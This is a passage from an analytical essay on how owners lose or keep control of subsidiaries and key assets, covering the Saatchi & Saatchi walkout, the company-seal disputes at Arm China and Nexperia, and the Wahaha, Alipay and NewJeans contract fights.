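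After Saatchi's letter the shares fell 8p to 138p, and the chief executive, Charles Scott, began what The Independent called an urgent round of talks with leading clients. On Monday 9 January three of the most senior executives resigned. They were Jeremy Sinclair, the acting chairman and chief creative director, Bill Muirhead, who ran North America, and David Kershaw, who chaired the British business. They told The Independent that they had had enough of power politics by big shareholders. Four more executives followed on Wednesday, and that evening the company lost the accounts of British Airways and Mirror Group, the newspaper publisher. The shares closed at 107.5p that day and at 102p on Friday, 35% lower than a month earlier.

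The lost business was small compared with the fall in the share price. *Great PR, Maurice, but there's life in Saatchi yet* (Hosking, 1995) put the revenue from British Airways and Mirror Group at under £10 million, less than 1.5% of the Saatchi group's total. A director said the British Airways account had been losing money. Almost everyone who left had worked at the London agency, which brought in 7% of revenue. Investors were evidently pricing in the possible loss of other clients, such as Mars, Toyota and Procter & Gamble.

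The biggest clients were also the hardest to move. A company with dozens of brands needs an agency with offices all over the world, and Hosking pointed out that there were few of those and that some already worked for a competitor. This protected the shareholders in a way that no employment contract could, though not completely. British Airways let Saatchi & Saatchi compete with the brothers' new agency for its £80 million annual advertising budget, most of which pays for media space and is not agency revenue. By June the new agency had won both British Airways and Mars, according to *Cordiant faces split* (Kay, 1995).

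In May the group, by now renamed Cordiant, dropped its threat to sue the brothers for conspiracy. In return, they agreed not to call themselves "New Saatchi" and not to recruit any more of its staff or clients until the following year. By then, about four months after the first resignations, Cordiant probably had few staff or clients left whom the brothers badly wanted.

Rajan and Zingales's point that the shareholders had never controlled Saatchi's talent or his relationships with clients and colleagues fits the London agency well but the whole group less well, because the businesses that produced the other 93% of the group's revenue had hardly lost anyone by mid-January. The shareholders also got what they asked for, since they had wanted Saatchi gone more than they wanted his accounts. M&G, the largest British shareholder, publicly attacked his record after the shares had fallen by a third.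 Unlike the Market Basket cousins, the shareholders would not take him back to stop the losses.

### What a parent can prepare for

A threat to walk out is easy to make, so a parent has to judge who would really do it. Market Basket's warehouse workers could stop the business and expect their jobs back if Demoulas won. Saatchi's executives had a new agency to join. In both cases, the people who acted first had a prospect of work afterwards, and there were few enough of them to organise quickly. A parent can learn less from a long list of supporters than from working out which few people could stop the revenue and what would happen to them afterwards.

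Threats from customers need the same scrutiny. Mars eventually took its advertising to the brothers, but within days of Saatchi's removal, Zenith, the group's media-buying company, had won back £5 million worth of Mars brands from its rivals. Marketing Week thought that Mars had made this decision before the crisis peaked, and that its media contracts were separate from its creative ones. Before dismissing a manager, a parent should ask which contracts each customer can end and how soon, because it will learn more from the answers than from an angry letter. Scott began his urgent talks after Saatchi had already invited clients to think about their future.

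Getting to know the managers one level down is probably the most useful preparation. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* argues that control over access can work better than ownership, and Demoulas seems to have understood this. He kept his lieutenants out of the boardroom so that the directors would have to deal with the company through him. They got round him only because one sister's son worked at the company and a few retired executives were willing to talk.

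All this takes time. The suspension came more than six years after Collins's election and nineteen months after the new majority formed. A board that decides in a hurry can do none of it, and OpenAI's directors faced their staff's letter within days. But a slow plan can leak, and a chief executive who hears of it can start organising before the board acts. The Market Basket directors kept their plan secret by hiring lawyers and publicists without a formal board meeting. Laster found that they technically lacked the authority to do this, but the committee and later the full board approved it, and he let it stand.

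## Company seals, bank accounts and supplies in Arm China and Nexperia

Market Basket's directors could replace Demoulas by voting, because nobody needed anything from him before dealing with his successor. In China, a board that dismisses a chief executive usually also has to recover the company seal, a stamp that he may still have. The British chip designer Arm took almost two years to replace the head of its Chinese joint venture, largely because he wouldn't hand over the seal. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, has lost all control of its Chinese factories, although it still owns the companies that run them.

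### Why a vote is not enough in China

Every Chinese company registers one person as its legal representative, whose acts bind the company. Under the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since July 2024, the representative must be a director or manager who acts on the company's behalf. Freshfields (2024) notes that it previously had to be, normally, the chairman or the general manager. Shareholders can limit the representative's powers or replace him, but they can't rely on the limit, or on a replacement not yet registered, against an outsider who dealt with him in good faith. If Calder were Chinese and its old chief executive signed a ten-year lease the day after his dismissal, while still registered as its representative, Calder would probably have to honour the lease unless the landlord knew of the dismissal.

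The company seal, also called a chop, is a registered stamp that authenticates the company's documents. According to Conventus Law (2020), it can bind a company to a contract without any signature, and companies use it more often than signatures because a signature requires finding the legal representative. The China-Britain Business Council lists employment contracts, official filings and the documents for opening a bank account among the seal's uses.

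Shareholders can choose a new legal representative, but according to Conventus Law they can't formally complete the change without the seal, because officials expect to see it on the application. If the old representative refuses to give it up, the shareholders can sue him for its return, which can take many months, or cancel it and have a new one carved, which is quicker but usually requires the original business licence. An executive who has both the seal and the licence can therefore block the quicker route and keep signing contracts during the lawsuit. Zhang, Xu and Li, in *Battle for the Company Seal*, warn foreign investors that removing an executive under the company's articles may not give them back control in practice.

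The current Company Law makes it easier to register the change, because the new legal representative signs the application and his predecessor can't block it by withholding a signature. But the law firm Pinsent Masons calls the filings tedious and time-consuming. The seal's importance at this stage rests more on the habits of officials and banks. Conventus Law expected those habits to change slowly, even though the courts had begun to give the seal less weight.

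A parent can prevent most of this with simple precautions before a dispute, but they are of little use once the executive has taken the seal. Conventus Law recommends having only one seal and telling regular business partners that a document needs both the seal and a signature. If the parent has no manager in China whom it trusts, it can leave the seal with an outside law firm or accountant.

### Arm China

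Arm earns its money by licensing processor designs. In 2018 it moved its Chinese business into a joint venture, Arm China, and sold 51% of the venture for about $775 million to a group of investors led by Hopu, a Chinese private equity firm. Arm kept the other 49%. Arm China received the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers. Allen Wu, who already ran Arm's business in China, became the venture's chief executive and legal representative.

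In June 2020 Arm China's board voted 7–1 to dismiss Wu. Arm and Hopu said that an investigation had found undisclosed conflicts of interest. The main complaint concerned Alphatecture, an investment firm Wu had set up on the side. Wu rejected the dismissal, and Arm China announced that he was still in charge. Hopu, the lead Chinese investor, sided with Arm, so the dispute was not simply between a foreign owner and a Chinese manager.

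Three months later Wu was still the registered legal representative and had both the seal and the business licences, according to Conventus Law. The board had named two interim chief executives, but they had little proof of their authority to show a bank or customer. Wu kept running the offices, and the staff could support him by coming to work as usual, whereas Demoulas had needed his to walk out. In July an open letter in the name of the staff asked the Chinese government to protect the company.

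Wu also controlled several of the entities through which investors held shares in Arm China. Some of these entities sued the company in Shenzhen, where it is based, to have the vote annulled. As its legal representative, Wu also formally represented the company they were suing. The lawsuits probably gave officials a reason to leave the register unchanged until a court ruled.

Arm could have stopped supplying designs to Arm China, which would have hurt Wu more than a lawsuit. But the venture was Arm's route to Chinese customers and still brought in about 18% of its revenue in the year to March 2022. The two companies therefore kept doing business while they disagreed about who ran Arm China. This kept the venture operating, but it also made it easier for Wu to wait out the dispute.

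SoftBank, the Japanese group that owned Arm, agreed in September 2020 to sell it to Nvidia for up to $40 billion. Nvidia would have inherited a minority stake in Arm China, whose chief executive, Wu, ignored his board, and the sale needed approval from Chinese as well as Western regulators. The dispute complicated the sale but did not cause it to fail. Nvidia and SoftBank gave up in February 2022 after American, British and European competition authorities raised concerns. SoftBank then decided to list Arm on the stock market, which required reliable accounts. In March 2022 Arm moved its shares in Arm China to another SoftBank company, which made Arm less dependent on figures from Wu.

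At the end of April 2022, officials in Shenzhen registered Liu Renchen as legal representative in Wu's place, and Arm China got a new seal. Liu became joint chief executive with Eric Chen of SoftBank's Vision Fund. Wu objected, but the new seal had made his obsolete. The board had been just as entitled to replace him in 2020, but this time officials acted on its decision. It may have helped that Liu was a local figure, from a research institute that the Shenzhen government had founded with Tsinghua University.

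With the new seal, Arm China's board had a chief executive who accepted its authority, but Arm did not regain the majority it had given up in 2018. In the prospectus for its 2023 stock market listing, Arm warned investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations. Arm's own indirect interest was by then about 4.8%, although the venture accounted for 24% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2023. The prospectus also described late payments and past difficulty in getting timely information from the venture.

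### How Wingtech lost its authority over Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and household appliances, and has its head office in Nijmegen. Before the dispute, it made wafers (the silicon discs that carry unfinished chips) in Europe and sent them to Dongguan in southern China for assembly and testing. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

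In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. In June 2025 American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a company on the list, which included Nexperia.

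The next day the Dutch economics minister issued an emergency order under the Goods Availability Act. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), for a year the company would need the government's permission to relocate parts of the business or dismiss executives. In Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025), people close to the dispute say that Zhang had planned to ship machines from Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China. IO+'s *Nexperia informs its employees that the company is Chinese* (2025) reports that he also wanted to use Nexperia's resources to help WingSkySemi, a chip factory he owned outside the Wingtech group, and that he took action against fellow directors who confronted him.

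Three Nexperia executives had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, a business court within the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The court issued its first orders on 1 October without hearing Wingtech. On 7 October, after an emergency hearing, it suspended Zhang as a director and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator, who votes them in Wingtech's place. It also appointed an outside director, Guido Dierick, and gave him a decisive vote. The finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive.

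Wingtech owned all of Nexperia but lost almost all its votes in about a week, while Teliporter's case in Delaware took 70 days. The speed mattered because the European managers were still in their jobs and could take over at once. If Zhang had replaced them first, the court would have had to find other people who knew how to run the factories.

Wingtech objects to how quickly the court acted and to the Dutch state's role. According to Just Auto, it appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025, arguing that the lower court had made its first decisions in a single day without hearing Wingtech's side. The Dutch government told parliament that its order and the court case were separate procedures, the first to protect the public interest and the second to protect Nexperia. It acknowledged that Zhang's conduct had prompted both and that the state had joined the court case as an interested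 party.

### How the Dutch head office lost its Chinese unit

The managers in Nijmegen now had formal authority over the whole group, including its Chinese subsidiaries. On 18 October the Chinese unit told its staff on WeChat to take instructions only from its own management. According to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*, it said employees would not breach work discipline by refusing outside instructions that the Chinese company's legal representative had not authorised, even those sent through Outlook or Teams. The statement gave employees a legal excuse for ignoring Nijmegen, and because it was public, each of them knew that the others had read it. When head office dismissed its global sales chief, John Chang, that month, the Chinese unit replied that the dismissal had no legal effect in China, as Evertiq's *Nexperia China questions dismissal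 of sales executive* (2025) reported.

By then a rumour had spread that Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen had stopped paying Chinese staff and cut off their access to its systems. Head office denied this, according to TechNode's *Nexperia denies allegations of halting salary payments and cutting off China operations* (2025). An employee confirmed that wages had arrived on time, according to the timeline in Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). The Chinese unit told staff that it would pay their salaries and bonuses itself, IO+ reports. The rumour helped the local managers, whoever started it, because staff who believed it had a reason to depend on them for pay.

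The Chinese unit needed its own income to pay wages without money from Nijmegen. In early November, Nexperia's head office accused it of misappropriating the Chinese companies' seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. A seal helps to open an account, and customers' payments into that account can then cover wages and supplies. The Chinese unit presumably thinks its legal representative can properly use the company's seal because he still holds that position. But the Dutch group owns the company's shares and says it never approved the bank accounts.

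On 4 October, China's commerce ministry had already banned the unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products. The ban stopped the unit's sales abroad, but it also put pressure on the Dutch side, because European carmakers needed the chips. At the end of October, after trade talks, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China promised exemptions from the ban. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order too. But he could not suspend the court's measures, as Nexperia pointed out the same day, so Zhang was still out of office and the administrator still held the shares. The company remained split, although the governments had settled much of what they could between themselves.

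By then head office had used its strongest means of pressure by cutting off wafers. It told customers on 29 October that it was halting direct supplies to the Dongguan plant because the plant refused to pay for them. The plant handled about half of Nexperia's volumes before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). The head of the Chinese unit put the share at about 70% of shipments in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Stopping the wafers was therefore bound to hurt head office as well.

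The two sides disagree about nearly every detail of the halt. In a letter to customers, which appears in NetEase's *凌晨!安世中国,强烈反对,郑重声明!* (2025), the Chinese unit said the halt began on 26 October. It denied owing anything and said head office in Nijmegen owed the plant 1 billion yuan, roughly $140 million, for goods. Head office says it delivered wafers throughout October. Both sides could be owed money, since the plant received wafers from the group and sold finished chips back to it.

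Both sides did agree that the plant wouldn't run out immediately. Head office estimated that it had enough wafers and finished products for several months. The Chinese unit told customers that its stock would last at least until the end of the year, and said it was already testing wafers from new suppliers. Although the two sides had largely stopped dealing with each other, head office was selling wafers directly to customers. Some customers evidently passed these on to the Chinese unit, which had a process for turning customers' wafers into production orders.

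On 3 March 2026, Nexperia's head office disabled the office accounts of all staff in China, according to the Chinese unit's notice in Gasgoo's *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates* (2026). The staff lost access to Office 365 and to SAP, the software that handles orders, and some production processes were disrupted. Three days later the unit said it had restored most operations. China's commerce ministry accused Nexperia of provoking new conflicts during negotiations, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry cautions Nexperia over actions threatening chip supply chain* (2026).

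Nexperia (2026) replied that it had only protected its systems. It said that since late 2025 the Chinese managers had set up their own email addresses, removed hard disks from company laptops and moved more than 100 computers and other devices to a separate network. It also said it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese unit had fixed any side effects within hours. The disruption was short in both versions. Unlike Harrow, head office in Nijmegen could switch off the accounts itself without asking anyone on site. But it did so after the Chinese unit had spent months preparing to work without them. Switching them off in October would probably have caused much more trouble for both customers and the local managers.

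Within a week the Chinese unit announced that it was producing chips of its own on 12-inch wafers, a size Nexperia doesn't make in Europe. Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production*, citing Reuters, reports that they included several kinds Nexperia also sells. The unit didn't name its supplier. Reuters noted that Zhang's WingSkySemi makes 12-inch wafers in Shanghai and had worked with Nexperia before the dispute. By September 2026 the unit's head was describing a rebuilt Chinese supply chain.

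In little more than four months, head office had lost much of the power it got from controlling the wafer supply. This fits Hart and Moore's theory, because the Chinese unit found that it could work without European wafers, at least for some products. Being cut off gave it a strong reason to try. Something similar happened with the computers. Cutting off supplies may still have been sensible if Nijmegen really wasn't being paid, but it was a poor way to make the local managers obey.

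### The court's second look

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. There were also indications that Zhang had changed the strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached, stopped following agreements with the economics ministry and restricted the powers of European managers, whose dismissal he had announced. The court found valid reasons to doubt how the company was managed. After the investigators report, it can consider whether there was mismanagement.

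The court also acknowledged that the split between the Chinese divisions and the rest of Nexperia had developed after its measures of October 2025. It concluded that the company needed calm and decisive management, free of the fight with its shareholder. The court could provide this only where people obeyed its appointees, who controlled the factories in Europe and Southeast Asia but by then had no influence in Dongguan.

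At the hearing in January, Wingtech's lawyers said the Dutch intervention "blindsided" the company and portrayed Zhang as an entrepreneur dealing with difficult geopolitics. Nexperia's lawyer replied that Wingtech's behaviour since October showed it was willing to put other interests above Nexperia's (The Independent, *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). After the ruling, Wingtech promised to "exhaust all legal means" to recover full control (Li, 2026, *China's Wingtech voices 'disappointment' over Dutch court ruling in Nexperia case*).

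The court stressed that it had not expropriated anyone. The shares still belong to Yuching Holding, Wingtech's Hong Kong subsidiary. The court left Yuching in control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. Wingtech therefore still owns Nexperia but cannot direct it, and Nexperia is in much the same position with its Chinese unit.

### Rival rulings

Since then each side has been winning in its own country's courts. Wingtech is suing Nexperia and others in China for 8 billion yuan, or $1.12 billion, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). In August the court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia (2026) said these were shares in Chinese subsidiaries over which it "has no control". The freeze had little effect on Nexperia's daily business, but it presumably makes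 the shares harder to sell or use in bargaining.

Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese companies in Amsterdam for $2 billion. It alleges that they broke internal agreements and built a competing supply chain, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and the figures.

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia China not to interfere with Nexperia's business or with the officials the court had appointed. It found that Wingtech's actions were meant to weaken those officials and were an abuse of law. The ruling requires Wingtech to withdraw two claims in a Dongguan lawsuit, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). One demands an end to the Dutch investigation, and the other demands all of Nexperia's shares free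 of charge if the investigation continues. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. If the ruling has no effect there, the fines matter only as far as the Dutch side can collect them elsewhere. Wingtech can't safely ignore them, because it has one large asset in the Netherlands, its interest in Nexperia. The local managers in Dongguan probably face much less risk.

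The court also confirmed that its officials may look for a long-term solution, and they will now ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and hold a minority stake in the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials say no decision has been taken to reduce Wingtech's ownership and deny that they are currently seeking to divide the company.

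They have a strong reason not to give in, since they believe export controls in several major markets would threaten Nexperia's survival if Wingtech regained control. In Harrow's calculation, this makes the value of giving in very low, so holding out makes sense even if the chance of recovering Dongguan is small. For Wingtech, a settlement that leaves it with a minority stake would make permanent a loss that the court still calls temporary.

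Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia booked the $1.18 billion loss and removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its consolidated accounts with effect from 1 October 2025. A company normally consolidates the subsidiaries it controls, so the removal indicates that Nexperia no longer controlled these five, although it still owned them. The loss includes $448 million of goodwill, the amount by which a business's book value exceeds that of its separate assets. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That was 9.3% more than in the previous quarter but about 25% below the quarterly average for 2024, when Nexperia still controlled the Chinese units.

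Nexperia's head office also says that it has received no substantive reply to its requests for the Chinese subsidiaries' financial data, although it has supplied extensive information for Wingtech's own accounts (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026). Even if head office recovered the seals tomorrow, it would have to find out what the subsidiaries had signed, borrowed and sold during the past year.

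### Why only Arm's dispute ended

Wu and Nexperia's Chinese managers both relied on the legal representative's position and the company seal, kept the staff working, and ignored people with a good claim to overrule them. But Wu had little protection once officials in Shenzhen decided to register someone else as legal representative. The Chinese investors' directors on his board had no obvious wish to keep him, and no government had publicly taken his side.

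Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen has no such officials to turn to. It owns the Chinese companies, so it could in principle appoint a new legal representative and ask for a new seal. But the officials who would have to register the change answer to a government that blames the Dutch intervention for the whole crisis. China's commerce ministry has publicly criticised head office, and a Chinese court has frozen its shares. The Dutch court has kept Wingtech from using its votes for over a year. Each side has formal authority that one country recognises, and in practice controls the factories that country can protect.

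The governments were one difference between the cases, and supplies were another. Wu depended on Arm for the designs he licensed, while Nexperia's Chinese unit could possibly get wafers from Zhang's own factory. Arm also had less reason to escalate the dispute, because Wu's company continued to bring in revenue. Two cases are too few to tell how Nexperia would have fared against local managers who had no other source of wafers. But the order of events at Arm suggests that registration mattered most there, since Arm removed Wu without having to cut off its designs.

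Keeping the company seal with a trusted outsider would have spared Arm much of its two-year dispute, and it might have slowed Nexperia's local managers when they wanted new bank accounts. It would not have lifted the export ban or made a Chinese court accept a Dutch administrator's instructions. A parent can defeat a manager who has only the paperwork on his side by correcting the paperwork, but if a government backs him, the parent needs that government's consent or a business that can survive without him.

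Nexperia is building the second of these by adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers, while the Chinese unit finds its own wafers. Tilger said in November 2026 that the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Both have less need to reunite with each month that they invest separately.

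## Who holds the brands, licences and contracts

Nexperia's Chinese managers could keep the Dongguan factory because they were already inside it. Legal rights sometimes protect a parent better when the asset is a brand, a payment licence or a recording contract, which nobody can physically occupy. The South Korean music company HYBE kept the girl group NewJeans under contract after removing the executive who created the group, and Google kept the AI lab DeepMind through years of requests for independence. But the French food company Danone lost a Chinese drinks brand to its joint-venture partner, and Yahoo lost its share of the payments service Alipay when Alipay left the company Yahoo had invested in. All four cases are easier to understand if we separate title, meaning legal ownership of an asset, from possession, meaning the practical ability to use it.

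### Danone and the Wahaha trademark

In 1996 Danone formed a joint venture with Hangzhou Wahaha Group, a drinks maker led by Zong Qinghou. Danone came to hold 51% of the venture through a Singapore company and had a majority on the board. But it left daily management to Zong, who filled the venture with relatives and Wahaha staff, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *Danone v. Wahaha and the China Joint Venture Lessons To Be Learned*. The arrangement was lucrative for both sides for ten years. By 2006 Wahaha was China's biggest drinks producer, with annual sales of $1.4 billion, and the venture earned 5–6% of Danone's worldwide profits, according to *Match and Mismatch* (2010).

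The partners had meant to transfer the Wahaha trademark to the venture. Harris Sliwoski explains that China's Trademark Office refused, because the mark belonged to a state-owned enterprise and could not pass to a private one. In May 1999 they signed an exclusive licence instead. To avoid trouble with registration, they filed only a short version that left out key terms. Danone had a promise that nobody outside the venture would use the name, but Wahaha Group still owned the trademark.

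Zong also ran companies outside the venture that sold drinks under the same name. Wahaha defends them by pointing out that it offered Danone ten subsidiaries in 1996 and Danone picked only four. That may explain why some companies stayed outside, but not why Zong's wife and daughter ran two of the main ones. The trade publication FoodBev reports that Zong agreed in 2006 to sell Danone a majority of the outside businesses for almost €400 million, then changed his mind.

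Danone went to court in June 2007. It claimed that the outside companies were costing it $25 million a month, according to CIPLawyer's *Wahaha gets latest laugh in trademark case ruling* (2008). Zong resigned as the venture's chairman, and a Danone executive, Emmanuel Faber, replaced him. Danone then had a majority of the shares, control of the board and the chairmanship, but staff and distributors published open letters backing Zong. Wahaha's labour union, which represented about 7,000 workers in the venture and 10,000 outside it, sued Danone for $1.4 million, according to FoodBev. Faber could hardly rely on these staff and distributors to sell the venture's Wahaha products and refuse those of the outside companies.

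Wahaha, meanwhile, asked the Hangzhou Arbitration Commission to end the trademark transfer agreement, and in December 2007 the commission did so. According to DairyReporter's *Court rules against Danone in Wahaha battle* (2007), Wahaha relied on a letter stating that the Trademark Office had rejected the transfer, while Danone cited a statement from the office that Wahaha had never properly submitted the applications. If Danone was right, Wahaha kept the brand because it had failed to do what it promised. Danone's lawyer said the arbitrators had got the basic facts wrong, according to the South China Morning Post's *Danone to appeal Wahaha brand ruling*, but the ruling stood.

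Danone did better in some other countries, where it froze the assets of ten offshore companies linked to Zong. By August 2008 the two sides had filed at least 25 lawsuits and arbitrations in five countries, and Wahaha had won most of them. No court stopped the outside companies from selling drinks in China.

The most important arbitration took place in Stockholm. The tribunal found that Wahaha had broken its non-competition and confidentiality agreements, but it issued its award on the day Danone settled in September 2009, according to China Briefing's *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone*. Danone sold its 51% for $450 million and dropped its claims. If it was losing $25 million a month, it had lost $675 million in the 27 months since it first sued, more than the sale price. The $450 million was worth about €310 million at the time, less than Danone had once agreed to pay for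 a majority of the outside companies alone.

An earlier award might have raised the price, but it would probably not have saved the venture. Danone would have had to enforce it in China against a partner that held title to the brand and controlled it through the factories, staff and distributors. Danone's best chance to protect itself came in the late 1990s, when it learned that the transfer had failed and could still have refused to invest more until the problem was fixed.

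### How Alipay left Alibaba Group

Alipay processes payments for Taobao, the online marketplace of Alibaba Group, a Chinese company incorporated in the Cayman Islands. In 2009 and 2010 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, moved Alipay in two steps to a Chinese company that he controlled, for about $50 million in all. Alibaba Group at first kept control of Alipay through contracts of a kind that many Chinese internet businesses use where the law restricts foreign ownership. Ma ended those contracts early in 2011.

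Yahoo owned 43% of Alibaba Group, and the Japanese group SoftBank was the other large outside shareholder. Yahoo told its investors about the transfer on 10 May 2011, according to China Daily (2011), and the hedge fund Greenlight Capital sold its Yahoo shares at a loss. The Washington Times (2011) reported that by the end of July Yahoo's share price had fallen by a quarter.

Ma's reason for the transfer was that Alipay needed a licence. China's central bank had announced in 2010 that payment companies would need one. It set out the conditions for Chinese-owned applicants but left those for foreign-owned applicants to later regulations. Ma argued that Alipay couldn't wait for these regulations, and that the central bank would treat control by contract as foreign control too. Alipay received its licence in May 2011, after the restructuring, according to CDRinfo's *Alibaba Group, Yahoo, and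 SoftBank Reach Agreement on Alipay*.

The licensing problem was therefore real, though it is hard to know whether the central bank would have accepted a less drastic solution. The rule doesn't explain why the Chinese owner had to be Ma, or why the price was so low for a business that later promised Alibaba at least $2 billion if it went public.

Yahoo and Alibaba disagreed about whether Alibaba's board had known of the transfer. Yahoo said that Alibaba's board and shareholders had not approved the 2010 transfer or the end of the contracts, and that it had heard of them only on 31 March 2011. Alibaba replied that its directors had discussed the matter repeatedly and had learned in July 2009 that most of Alipay had passed into Chinese ownership. The four-person board included Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. If Yahoo's version is right, the two men were not told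 about the sale of a major subsidiary despite their board seats. Yahoo knew about the change of ownership for almost two years before it objected if Alibaba's version is right.

By then a lawsuit could achieve little. Ma's company owned Alipay, his managers ran it, and a court order returning it to a foreign-owned group would have endangered its licence. But Yahoo and SoftBank still had some leverage, because Alipay needed Taobao, which belonged to Alibaba Group. Much of Ma's wealth was also in Alibaba shares, which would be worth less if investors feared that other subsidiaries might be moved out of the group too.

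The three companies settled on 29 July, 80 days after Yahoo's disclosure. Alipay would keep serving Taobao on preferential terms and pay Alibaba 49.9% of its pre-tax profit, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba settles Alipay dispute with Softbank, Yahoo*. The payments were small at first because the business was only "marginally profitable", according to Alibaba's finance chief, Joseph Tsai. If Alipay was listed or sold, Alibaba would receive between $2 billion and $6 billion, Fox Business' *Alibaba, Yahoo, Softbank reach pact over Alipay* reported. Ma and Tsai were personally parties to Alibaba, SoftBank and Yahoo's *Framework Agreement* (2011), so the promise did not depend on Alipay alone.

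The payment was to be 37.5% of Alipay's value within those limits, so Alibaba would gain nothing from growth beyond $16 billion. In 2020 Alipay's parent company, Ant, came close to a listing that valued it at more than $300 billion. By then Alibaba had negotiated an end to the cap and obtained a 33% stake in Ant. The original shareholders recovered money and a minority stake, but Ma still made the decisions about Alipay.

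### HYBE and the NewJeans contracts

HYBE owned 80% of the record label ADOR, and ADOR's chief executive, Min Hee-jin, owned most of the rest. The label's only act was NewJeans, whose five members had signed seven-year exclusive contracts in 2022. In April 2024 HYBE audited the label and accused Min of attempting a "management takeover" (Kang, 2026, *Min Hee-jin Wins First Trial in HYBE Put-Option Case*). HYBE called a shareholders' meeting to dismiss her.

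On 30 May, the day before the meeting, a Seoul court temporarily barred HYBE from using its 80% of the votes to dismiss Min. HYBE had promised in a shareholders' agreement to keep her in office for five years, and the court thought the evidence against her was too weak to release HYBE from that promise.

But the order protected only Min. HYBE used the meeting to replace ADOR's other two directors, who were her allies, and in August the new board removed her as chief executive. She went back to court to seek reinstatement and lost, because HYBE's promise as a shareholder didn't bind ADOR's directors. ADOR asked her to keep producing NewJeans, but she resigned as a director, according to Asia News Network's *Court rules NewJeans must stay with Ador, upholding exclusive contract*.

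In November 2024 the members said that ADOR had broken their contracts and that they were leaving. They tried to continue under a new name, NJZ (Music Business Worldwide, *NewJeans lose contract battle with label*). Four months later the Seoul Central District Court barred them from working independently or signing with another agency. The court noted that Min's job had never been a condition of their contracts and that ADOR could hire another producer (TenAsia, *Court Rules Against NewJeans' Contract Termination, Upholds Exclusive Agreement with ADOR*). Financial News reports that the members' objections and appeals against the injunction failed, as did two attempts at mediation.

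On 30 October 2025 the same court ruled that the contracts were valid until 2029, according to The Express Tribune's *NewJeans lose appeal against ADOR, court says exclusive contracts valid until 2029* (2025). The March injunction had mattered more in practice, because after it no rival agency or concert promoter could safely deal with the group, and the members had to wait for the final judgment without income from a new career.

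In the walkout model, an engineer at Calder with a job offer worth 7 leaves if she expects more than a quarter of her colleagues to go. If a court forbids her to work for anyone else, leaving is worth 0, and she leaves only if she expects more than five-sixths of them to go.

No court could force NewJeans to perform, though. After the October judgment, the members' lawyers said that trust had broken down completely and that a return to normal work was impossible. The Korea Times' *Legal victory opens new chapter for Min Hee-jin* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Hanni, Haerin and Hyein had returned to ADOR and Minji had not. ADOR had removed the fifth member, Danielle. It is suing her, one of her relatives and Min over the group's delayed return, though it has reduced its claim from 43.1 billion won to 33.1 billion won ($21.5 million), according to The Korea Times' *ADOR reduces damages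 claim against ex-CEO, ex-NewJeans member by $6.5 mil* (2026). HYBE still has the contracts, but it no longer has the five-member group it fought to keep.

HYBE has also lost several lawsuits against Min, though none of these rulings changes who holds the members' contracts. In February 2026 a court ordered it to buy her ADOR shares for $17.6 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *HYBE ordered to pay former ADOR CEO Min Hee-jin $17.6m*. The judges accepted that she had approached investors about making ADOR independent, but thought she had assumed this would need HYBE's approval. They found too little evidence that she had tried to take the group with her. HYBE has signalled it will appeal. In November another of its labels, Belift Lab, lost a 2 billion won damages claim over Min's statement that one of its groups had copied NewJeans (The Korea Times' *Belift Lab loses damages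 suit against ex-ADOR CEO over alleged defamation* (2026)). Noizii's *Korean Judge Dismisses Defamation Suit Against Ador Founder Amidst NewJeans Legal Disputes* (2026) reports two such defeats for HYBE labels.

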